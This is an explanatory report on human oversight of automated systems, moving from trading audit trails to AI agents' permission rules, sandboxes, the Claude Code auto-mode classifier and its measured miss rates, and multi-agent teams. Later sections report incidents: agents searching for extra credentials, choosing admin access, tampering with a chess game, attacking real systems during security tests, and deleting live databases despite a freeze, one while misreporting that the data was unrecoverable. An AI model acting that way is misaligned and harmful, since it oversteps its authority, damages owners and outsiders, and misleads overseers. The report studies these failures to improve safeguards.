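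Cost was the main reason for these cuts. The CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024, more than ten times the 14.6 trillion a year that its planners expected. In 2016 the SEC estimated that the CAT would cost about $56 million a year to run, but the first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. After several rounds of savings, the budget for 2026 is about $156 million.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail from the exchanges and pay for it with money from Congress. Firms would report substantially the same data (Randall, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, 2026) and would have to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal standard time (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026). The proposal is open for comment until 25 January 2027.

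Even so, time stamps alone can't show which of two firms acted first in a fast exchange. Two clocks that each meet the standard can differ by 100 milliseconds, and a program that acts every ten microseconds takes 10,000 actions in that time. The chain of identifiers helps when both firms handled the same order.

The CAT also doesn't cover a firm's internal software. It could have shown investigators that 212 customer orders at Knight had turned into millions of trades, but not that a reused flag had switched on an old function. To find that out, they needed Knight's code and its installation records.

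### Cancelling trades after the fact

American exchanges can cancel a trade if its price was "clearly erroneous". After the market closed on 6 May 2010, they agreed to cancel every trade priced at least 60 per cent above or below the 2:40 p.m. price, which came to more than 20,000 trades.

Suppose a stock was trading at $40 at 2:40, so the exchanges cancelled every trade at $16 or less. An investor who had sold 1,000 shares at $15.90 got them back. Another who had sold 1,000 at $16.10 did not, and was left with $23,900 less than the shares were worth at 2:40.

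The cancellations could also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. A trader might have bought 1,000 shares at $15.90 and sold them at $38 as the price recovered, for a profit of $22,100. The exchanges would then have cancelled the purchase but not the sale, so the trader would still have owed the buyer 1,000 shares. If the price had returned to $40, the trader would have lost $2,000 buying them.

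This trader had helped stop the fall by buying when few others would. According to the joint report on the crash, uncertainty about which trades will stand can make people less willing to buy and sell. Many traders also complained that the exchanges had chosen the 60 per cent threshold by an opaque process. In September 2010 the SEC approved thresholds fixed in advance. For example, when an event affects more than 20 stocks, exchanges cancel trades at least 30 per cent away from the reference price.

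With a fixed threshold, traders can predict which trades will be cancelled, but many mistaken trades will stand. After Knight's error in 2012, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks. Knight therefore bore most of the cost of its error, which is fairer to those who had traded with it and gives other firms a stronger reason to check their software.

Even this limited form of reversal depends on unusual conditions. An exchange has authority over both parties to a trade, has an agreed record of what they did, and acts within hours. Once the shares or money have passed to others, reversing the original trade can remove the basis for later ones.

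### How much a sample reveals

Reviewers who can't read everything may read a random sample. Let *q* be the share of actions they review and *d* the probability that they recognise a bad action when they see it. The chance of catching any one bad action is then *qd*, and the chance of missing it is 1 − *qd*. If there are *k* bad actions and the chances are independent,

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − qd)ᵏ

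The table assumes that reviewers recognise 80 per cent of the bad actions they read:

| Share reviewed | 1 bad action | 10 bad actions | 50 bad actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 34% | 87% |
| 20% | 16% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 100% | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Reviewing a 5 per cent sample is therefore a reasonable way to find an error that the machine keeps repeating, but it is very likely to miss a single disaster. On average, the machine has taken 25 bad actions by the time reviewers catch one, so if each costs $1,000, the damage has reached $25,000.

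The formula overestimates the chance of catching repeated errors if reviewers have blind spots. Suppose the 80 per cent is an average because reviewers always recognise four fifths of the kinds of error and never recognise the rest. The chance of catching a habit of 50 similar errors then falls from 87 to 74 per cent. It can't rise above 80 per cent however many more errors follow, because reviewers would miss the remaining kinds even in a complete review.

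Reviewers can catch more serious problems by choosing what to read instead of sampling at random. If the secretary agent described earlier handles 240 items in a day, a 5 per cent sample is 12 items, or 36 minutes' work at three minutes each. Perhaps four of the 240 send a document outside the research group. If the reviewer reads all four and a random eight of the others, the work takes the same time, but the chance of catching a particular bad disclosure rises from 4 per cent to 80. This works as long as people can tell which actions matter most from their type.

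Some harm doesn't show in any single action. In an example from Baum and colleagues, the secretary agent declines meetings for good reasons, such as a slot that is already full. Over a week, the refusals fall disproportionately on students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. A reviewer who checks a sample of refusals might approve every one, and has to compare totals to find the problem. If the agent refused 18 of 20 students and 22 of 80 other people, for instance, the pattern would be obvious.

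### Set an agenda, let the agent act, inspect, revise

People can spot a problem in the totals only if they know what the totals should look like. Baum and colleagues therefore want the "principal", the person the agent works for, to write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It sets out the purposes of the work, the limits of the agent's authority, the values and commitments the agent should weigh, and when the agent must consult a person.

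The secretary agent's purpose might be to handle routine correspondence. Its limits might include not sending unpublished manuscripts outside the group. The commitments might include supervising students. The agent might have to ask when it can't tell whether a sender is a collaborator or a journalist.

An agenda is broader than an action envelope, which under Armesto and Kolb's definition permits an action only if all four conditions hold. The commitments in an agenda can outweigh one another, and a new fact can change the result. For example, the agent may normally refuse an unexpected request from a journalist, but perhaps not if the journalist is also a long-standing collaborator. An agenda is closer to how people make such decisions, but software can't check it as easily as a limit on a fare.

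After the agent has acted, the principal reviews the results and revises the agenda. In doing so, the principal can discover commitments they held but had never written down, such as putting students before press interviews, and conflicts that the agenda left open. The review can also give affected people a chance to object. Some reviews might take place daily and others over months, because a harmful pattern may emerge only across many tasks.

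To support this work, the system must let the principal express reasons as well as flat rules. It must keep records that a person, not only a machine, can read and compare with those reasons, and it must apply revisions promptly.

Baum and colleagues identify four ways in which the cycle can fail. The examples in the table apply them to the secretary agent:

| Failure | Example | Who answers for it |
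|---|---|---|
| Specification: the agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | The principal never mentions that students have priority | The principal |
| Translation: the agenda doesn't reach the agent in a usable form | The system reduces the priority to a search for the word "student" | The provider of the system |
| Compliance: the agent doesn't follow the agenda | The agent has the instruction but refuses the students anyway | The provider |
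| Inspection: nobody compares the results with the agenda | The principal never looks at the week's refusals | The principal, or the provider if the records are unreadable |

The argument is philosophical and includes no experiments, but earlier accidents fit the scheme. The requirement that Mars Polar Lander ignore its touchdown sensors at high altitude never reached the software, which was a translation failure. Knight's unread warning emails resemble a failure of inspection.

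The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A more careful agenda would not have helped Mars Polar Lander. But the distinction may be hard to apply when something goes wrong. If an agent refuses the students, the principal may not be able to tell whether the agent misread the instruction or disregarded it, and the provider can reply that the instruction was unclear.

The cycle also takes a lot of work. The Perseverance rover's team plans, runs, inspects and revises every few days, but it has specialists for each stage and can usually measure whether an activity succeeded. A research leader with a secretary agent has neither advantage. Baum and colleagues accept that an unsupported person will fail at this work even if the system is well designed. They conclude that if a high-risk agent can't meet their requirements, its owners should postpone using it.

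### Answering without fault

Suppose the principal writes a sensible agenda and inspects the results carefully, but the agent still exposes a confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen. The principal didn't control the action and wasn't negligent, so on many accounts of responsibility, nobody is responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

Baum and colleagues argue that the principal must still answer for the harm, meaning that people with a stake in the matter, such as the author of the draft, may demand an explanation. The principal can justify what happened, admit that it was wrong but offer an excuse, argue that the harm lay outside their role or that the agent didn't cause it, or apologise. The principal owes an answer whether or not they were at fault, though they may be blamed if the answer is inadequate.

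The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for harm they had an opportunity to avoid, and nobody can avoid what they can't foresee. The reply, which Maximilian Kiener developed in earlier work, is that the principal had a different kind of opportunity: they could take precautions against disclosures in general, even though they could not have stopped this particular one. Taking those precautions was part of the principal's role, so the principal owes an account of how they carried out that task.

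This argument is persuasive for familiar kinds of harm, such as leaks. It is weaker for harms nobody had thought of, because nobody could have taken precautions against them. Much therefore depends on how broadly we define the principal's role. If the role is "protecting confidential work", it covers almost any leak, but if it is "checking the recipients of manuscripts", it covers very few.

The claim doesn't settle who pays compensation. The principal and the provider can each owe a full explanation for the same harm, since one's duty to explain doesn't reduce the other's. The account also leaves out cases with several principals or several interacting agents, and cases where the principal is an organisation, which would include many of the agents that companies use.

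One objection concerns moral luck, which arises when our judgement of people depends on events they didn't control. Two research leaders might write identical agendas, but only one receives the unusual message that leads to a leak. Baum and colleagues concede that their account redistributes luck without removing it. They reply that whether a principal must answer for harm doesn't depend on fault, and that luck affects only whether the answer ends in a justification, an excuse or blame. But luck also affects who is asked to answer, because the luckier leader has no harm to explain. Records of near misses, like JPL's high water marks, would make this less arbitrary, because they could expose the same weakness in both agendas.

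Another objection is that agendas, inspection records and lists of revisions can create an illusion of control. A company could produce these documents without changing anything its agent does. Baum and colleagues say their requirements make this pretence easier to identify, but admit that they don't prevent it. A practical test is to plant known errors among the records and count how many the reviewers find. Airports test baggage screeners this way by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures. The result is also a direct estimate of *d* in the sampling formula.

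### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

In the European Union, human oversight of some AI systems is also a legal duty. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, but probably not the secretary agent.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. At present the duties bind a company only if no postponement covers its system.

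The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice anomalies and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system in a safe state. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the company that uses the system must assign this work to competent people and follow the provider's instructions. Other articles require automatic logs, which companies must normally keep for at least six months.

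Baum and colleagues argue that their approach is compatible with these duties. Comparing the records with the agenda helps people notice anomalies, and written reasons help them interpret the output. The ability to revise the agenda, along with automatic safeguards that hand decisions to a person, is meant to cover overriding and stopping the system.

The last part of this argument is the weakest. Revising an agenda on Friday doesn't undo an email the agent sent on Tuesday. A stop button satisfies the wording of the Act, but it protects people only if someone can press it in time and the system can then enter a safe state. Article 14 requires effective oversight while the system is in use, so a company could hardly comply by reading logs afterwards. It would need reliable triggers that pause the agent before a serious step until a person responds.

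Baum and colleagues leave two legal questions open. The first is whether an agent that falls short of their requirements also breaches Article 14, which they leave to case-by-case assessment. The second is whether a company that writes a detailed agenda has legally made a "substantial modification" to the system. If so, it would take on the provider's duties as well as its own, which could discourage companies from writing careful agendas.

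## How AI agents are bounded when they run unattended

A trigger that pauses an agent matters most when the agent works for hours with nobody watching. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

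METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures a task's difficulty, and that agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can run unsupervised for 27 hours. At five times human speed, it would finish a task that takes a person 27 hours in about five and a half. An agent can also run far beyond its horizon by doing short tasks one after another. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

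Estimates of AI time horizons are uncertain. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the times recorded for humans could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The same proportional increase in horizon also doesn't always represent the same progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI models as tasks taking 30, so a model can move from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

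METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most jobs. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style estimates of time horizons with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times Google's. He inferred the estimates from a general index of capability, so the ratios are rough, but they are a good reason not to set an agent's limits by its time horizon.

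Most agents still run for short periods. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code, its agent for programmers, worked before it stopped or a user intervened. The median was 45 seconds, according to a summary on the site jc-aiwiki. The longest 0.1% of stretches lasted more than about 45 minutes in January 2026, compared with 25 minutes in October 2025. The Decoder reports that Anthropic contrasted such figures with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. Part of the gap arises because METR's estimate is in human time and Anthropic's figures are in machine time. An agent working at five times human speed would finish a five-hour task in an hour.

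### One command and its checks

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example from the company's log of incidents. A programmer asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of changes to a program). The agent lists the branches on the team's shared server, picks those whose names match a pattern, and proposes a command to delete them, but the programmer may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

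Products arrange their checks differently, but a command like this can meet four of them:

1. A permission rule allows the command, refuses it or asks a person. Reading a file changes nothing, so the rules usually allow it. Deleting something on a shared server should at least lead to a question.
2. An isolated environment, or sandbox, restricts the files and network addresses that the command can reach. If the sandbox has no route to the server, the deletion fails even if a rule allowed it.
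3. The server checks the agent's credentials, such as a password or an access token. A token that permits changes to only one branch can't delete the others.
4. A log records the command, the decision and the result.

Permission rules are the easiest of these limits to get around by accident, because they match the text of a command. If a rule blocks a delete command, an agent can still delete the same files with a short program. A rule that lets an agent run any Python program therefore lets it do almost anything. Sandboxes and credentials limit the agent however the command is written.

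Sandboxes and restricted credentials have drawbacks. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Restricting an agent's credentials protects little if the agent can find others with more access. In one case from Anthropic's log, an agent whose access failed partway through a task began searching configuration files for other tokens. An agent can also create more access than a task needs. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, it chose a role with full administrative control, and an automatic check stopped it.

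### Budgets, checkpoints and escalation

A budget limits how much money an agent may spend, how long it may run or how many actions it may take. METR, for instance, limits the time and the number of tokens each test run can use. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process and developers pay for.

These limits stop different failures. Suppose an agent costs $10 an hour to run and at 8 p.m. gets stuck repeating a failed test every 20 seconds. A $50 budget stops it at 1 a.m., after 900 repeats. A limit of 200 actions stops it after 67 minutes, but would also cut short a sound task that needed 300. The cap on running costs doesn't cover what the agent buys, so an agent with a payment account needs a separate cap on purchases. As with trading desks, the owner also needs a limit on the total. Budgets like these don't prevent an agent from deleting a database, which may take one cheap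 command.

A checkpoint is a saved state that people can return to. Programmers often have checkpoints already because Git, the standard software for tracking changes to code, keeps every version they commit. If an agent commits its work every half hour and someone notices a mistake immediately, going back loses at most half an hour of work. If the mistake goes unnoticed until morning, people may also have to discard the work built on it.

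Returning to a checkpoint restores only what the checkpoint copied, so it can't undo a sent email or a payment. Some Git commands also discard uncommitted changes. Before such a command runs, Claude Code now passes the state of the project to the model that approves actions, so that the model can account for what the command would destroy.

Escalation means handing a decision to a person. It works badly at night, because an agent that asks a question at 1 a.m. may wait seven hours for an answer. The developer has to decide whether the agent should wait, do other work in the meantime or shut down. Claude Code shuts down if it needs to escalate while running without a user interface.

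### Why asking every time breaks down

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests probably concerned safe commands, so that figure alone doesn't prove users were careless. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they seem to pay more attention to a whole plan than to single steps.

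Anthropic tested the users' attention directly. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and did not tell them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it had no effect.) Anthropic also gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a second AI model approves or blocks actions:

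| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89 per cent. Using both would have caught 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone. The testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, which is the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

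The experiment probably underestimates careful users, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. But even the early figure of 17 per cent is very low for clearly dangerous commands, and low stakes alone do not easily explain the decline within sessions.

Many users had already stopped answering permission questions. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. Anthropic's earlier study found that new users let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 per cent. In a part of the study reprinted by The Greek Courier (2026),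 Anthropic cautions that some of this shift may reflect people changing a default they disliked, and not only growing trust.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is still live oversight, which works only while they are at the screen.

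### A second model as the approver

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. Harmless actions, such as reading files, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, which people can review later in Git. An AI model called a classifier decides whether to allow or block every other action. When auto mode came out, the classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

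The classifier works in two stages. The first quickly gives a yes-or-no answer and is biased towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the same model reviews the action again with step-by-step reasoning, and the second answer is final. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, because they might contain an attacker's instructions.

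When an agent's action is blocked, the agent gets the reason and may try a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval.

Anthropic measured two kinds of error. A false alarm blocks a harmless action, and a miss allows a dangerous one:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
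| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but misses more of the dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

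The 17 per cent miss rate is the most relevant figure for ordinary use and also the least certain. It comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. Those cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may be worse at catching those.

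Even a low rate of false alarms can end a long run. At 0.4 per cent, an agent that takes only harmless actions will be blocked an average of 20 times in 5,000 actions, which would shut down an agent running overnight without a user interface. Raising the limit on blocks would keep it working but would also give a misbehaving agent more attempts.

Outside tests have given very different results. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich wrote 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for four kinds of maintenance work, including cleaning up branches and cancelling jobs. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how much damage a mistake could do and how risky the action was. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the agent took 253 actions. Another Claude model judged which were dangerous, and people checked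 its judgements. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 dangerous actions (81 per cent) and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones (19.8 per cent).

The 81 per cent miss rate is consistent with Anthropic's 17 per cent, because the researchers chose requests in which the user's wishes were unclear, where the classifier is weakest. So an owner can't infer much from a single miss rate about how the classifier will perform on a new kind of work. People who leave an agent running overnight on a brief instruction are particularly exposed to the classifier's weakness on unclear requests.

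Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 7 per cent of them after the changes, down from 12 per cent. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that the agent would read. It tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. If the ten attempts at each scenario count as one trial, the upper bound on the success rate is about 4 per cent. Without auto mode, the attacks succeeded on average 0.09 per cent of the time against Anthropic's latest models, so the models themselves provided most of the protection.

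Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with the testers because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

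Automatic approval means agents ask people fewer questions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that its classifier blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it checks, and that about 7 per cent of conversations have at least one interruption. None of these figures shows whether the remaining questions are the ones a person needs to answer.

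Anthropic doesn't treat the classifier as sufficient. At launch, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended running auto mode in isolated environments, and the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### A thousand agents on one proof

One person can barely keep up with a single agent's requests, and developers now run agents in large teams. In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents had written in 11 days under a researcher's direction. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents then reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them. Their starting material included 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the earlier work.

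The team had one lead agent and 999 helpers. Each ran in a sandbox on its own virtual machine, with no internet access. The only way out of a sandbox was a gateway, which passed requests to the AI model, a shared store of code and a shared database. The agents used the database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. Anthropic had first tried running the agents on a single shared machine, but more than half of its runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

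A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. People could not have done this checking themselves, because the agents produced about 2 billion tokens, or perhaps 1.5 billion words. One person reading 240 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 52 years to read them all.

The agents wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step, so nobody had to read it all. A faulty proof would have failed that check, however the agents had arrived at it. The agents also had no outside accounts to misuse and no customers to harm. The project is good evidence that a large team of agents can run inside tight boundaries when a computer can check the result, but most office work has no comparable automatic check.

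Claude Code's classifier makes two extra checks when one agent delegates to another. It checks the instruction before the second agent receives it, because that agent will treat the instruction as if it came from the user, so a task the user never requested can look fully authorised. It also reviews everything the second agent did before the results go back, in case something that agent read has hijacked it. If this review finds a problem, the first agent receives a warning along with the results.

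Agents that work for different people are harder to manage. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. The agents cooperated well when one could use another like a tool, with a clear request and result, but had trouble interacting as equals with separate goals.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from three companies in four simulated settings where agents shared something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

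The remedies depended on the setting. Naming a leader and stating priorities helped agents that shared a budget. For the food orders, requiring agents to read their messages before placing an order rescued more failed orders than running them again. That rule restricts the sequence of actions, like the one that stopped Earth Observing-1 from erasing images it had not yet sent.

### Approval by risk and earned autonomy

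If people can't usefully approve everything, someone has to decide which actions still need them. The 2026 Singapore Consensus ties approval to an action's risk and reversibility, and holds that an agent should earn its autonomy. Auto mode's default settings already follow the first part fairly closely:

| Action | Can people undo it? | Default in auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | Nothing to undo | Runs without a check |
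| Editing a file in the project | Usually, with Git | Runs without a check |
| Deleting branches on a shared server | Not always | Blocked unless the user clearly asked for it |
| Sending secrets outside the company | No | Blocked until the user leaves auto mode or runs the command personally |

This kind of grading depends on facts about the agent's environment. Sending code to a team's private repository is routine, but sending it to a public one could leak it irreversibly. Anthropic therefore added a check for whether the destination is public or private.

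An agent needs a record of performance to earn autonomy, and approval rates are a poor one. If users approve 97 per cent of requests without reading many of them, the agent has shown only that its requests rarely attract attention. The Perseverance rover's planner earned its wider limits through staged trials with defined tasks and a count of failures. An office agent could be tested the same way, one type of action at a time. A company might first let it draft refunds, then let it issue refunds of up to $20 while staff check every one, and raise the limit after several hundred correct decisions.

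Other proposals reserve certain decisions for people no matter how good the agent's record is. Armesto and Kolb's travel agent can never buy a ticket without approval, and the EU requires human oversight of high-risk systems, with no exemption that an agent can earn.

These approaches lead to the same decisions about most everyday actions but differ on rare, severe ones. A good record can justify letting an agent issue small refunds, because it makes thousands of them and each mistake is cheap. But an agent might have to decide whether to delete a company's main database only once a year, so a record long enough to justify trusting it with that decision would take centuries to build. For such actions, a fixed rule requiring a person to decide is easier to defend.

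That rule protects the database only if the person considers the request. Anthropic's experiment suggests that the person will probably approve a request that arrives as the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon. A company that reserves a decision for people therefore has to ask them much less often about everything else. It should probably also present the decision as part of a plan, since users rejected plans 13 times as often as single commands.

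## Which methods carry over to AI agents

Spacecraft engineers and trading firms could rely on fixed limits and automatic stops partly because of conditions they seldom had to state. JPL did write some of them down. Its practice does not require a spacecraft's protective software to guard against sabotage or operator errors, or usually against design mistakes. These exclusions kept the software simple. Engineers could assume that the spacecraft was well designed, though its parts might fail, and that its operators were competent and wanted it to survive.

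The owner of an AI agent needs protection against operator error, such as a vague instruction left for the agent overnight; sabotage, such as a web page with hidden instructions for the agent; and something like a design fault, such as training that has made the model too persistent. The older methods can still help, but some of the conditions they depend on are much easier to recreate for an agent than others.

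### Commands and sensors

Earth Observing-1's planner could schedule only the activities in its model, so engineers could check each one for hazards. An agent with a command line can write a new program for every task, so its owner must instead list what it may access, such as folders, servers and accounts. That list is short, but it works only if the computer is set up the way the owner thinks it is.

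In September 2026 a developer asked Claude Code to repair copies of his files without touching the originals. Ten of the eleven tasks went smoothly, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). For the last one, the agent had to clear a test area containing 614 folders that were pointers to the originals. It followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 working files along with about 7,300 test files. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that this took just over 100 seconds. If the developer had run the agent under an account that could only read the originals, the operating system would have refused to delete them, even through the pointers.

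Spacecraft also had sensors that measured hazards directly, such as heat or the angle to the Sun, independently of the planning software. For an agent, often no instrument measures the fact that makes an action dangerous, such as whether a database is a test copy or the live one. Fortune (2026) reports that a small set-up mistake on a new laptop led an agent to erase a live course website instead of cleaning up duplicates. The site's owner, Grigorev, recovered his data with help from Amazon's cloud service. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data.

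Software can substitute for the missing sensor. The server that holds the live database can carry a label that the agent can't change, and refuse destructive commands from any account meant for test work. This check is independent of the agent's own view of where it is. It works for questions with a fixed answer, such as whether a database is live, but it can't establish whether a customer would welcome a particular email.

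### Faults that look for another way

Unlike a stuck valve blocked by software, an agent usually tries a different route when its command fails, because its users want it to finish the job. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 model to win at chess against a program it couldn't beat. The model tampered with the game's files or software in 88 per cent of its runs.

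An imperfect rule gives less protection against an agent that keeps trying different actions than against a part that fails once. Suppose a rule has a gap that lets through one in every 1,000 possible actions. A single random failure has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting through. An agent that makes 1,000 different attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, even if it chooses them blindly.

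Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives the most detailed account of such persistence. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Each model had to find a piece of information hidden at a fictional target. The instructions did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack. They said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test connected to the internet. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

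| Model | What it did | How it explained its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
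| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated outside systems | Decided it was on a copy of the whole internet, and stopped when it realised it wasn't |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet analysed this case as closely |

In July, Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures, in which models attacked real systems because they thought the systems were simulated. By September, it instead attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, which favoured whatever let the model continue, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and given it clearer evidence that it was on the real internet. The model then mentioned possible harm more often but kept attacking, and stopped only when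 the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no sign that any model had a goal beyond its task or tried to hide what it did.

Despite the words "no internet access", nothing blocked access to the internet. Anthropic believes that real isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The main lesson for anyone who sets an agent's limits is that they have to work whether or not the agent agrees to them. Instructions are still worth writing, because Opus 4.7 was much less likely to proceed when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

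Owners can also treat repeated attempts to pass a limit as an alarm. Anthropic tested auto mode, Claude Code's automatic approver, on the recorded actions. It would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, and the model often responded to a block by trying something similar. Auto mode brings in the user after three blocks in a row. If blocks were independent, any three consecutive actions by Mythos 5 would have a 29 per cent chance of triggering that rule. Auto mode would have blocked only 7 per cent of the internal research model's actions, probably because its work looked like an ordinary exercise. At that rate, three blocks in a row would be very rare, and reaching the limit of 20 blocks in a session would take about 286 actions. Counting blocks therefore works only if the approver can recognise most of the dangerous actions.

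### Stopping and undoing

An agent that edits files has a better safe state than almost any vehicle. When its owner halts it, the files stay as they are, whereas a stopped vehicle may still use power or drift into something. Halting the agent can cause problems if it is halfway through a change to a live system, or if other programs keep acting on its half-finished work. Designers can require each change either to finish completely or to have no effect, as databases already do for bank transfers.

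The agent also needs a way to stop on its own. The early version of Opus 4.6 lacked one and attacked real systems after failing to abandon its task. JPL's engineers never had to teach a spacecraft that safe mode was an acceptable outcome, but AI agents may need that kind of training. Anthropic has begun to train models on deliberately impossible tasks, rewarding them only for accepting failure.

An agent's owner can often reverse an action more easily than NEAR's controllers, who could not get their fuel back, because computers can copy data easily. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. It held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but nothing enforced it. The agent then told him he couldn't get the data back, but he tried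 a rollback anyway and it worked, as Vanlightly recounts. Replit had stated in its documentation that rollbacks covered database changes, The Stack notes.

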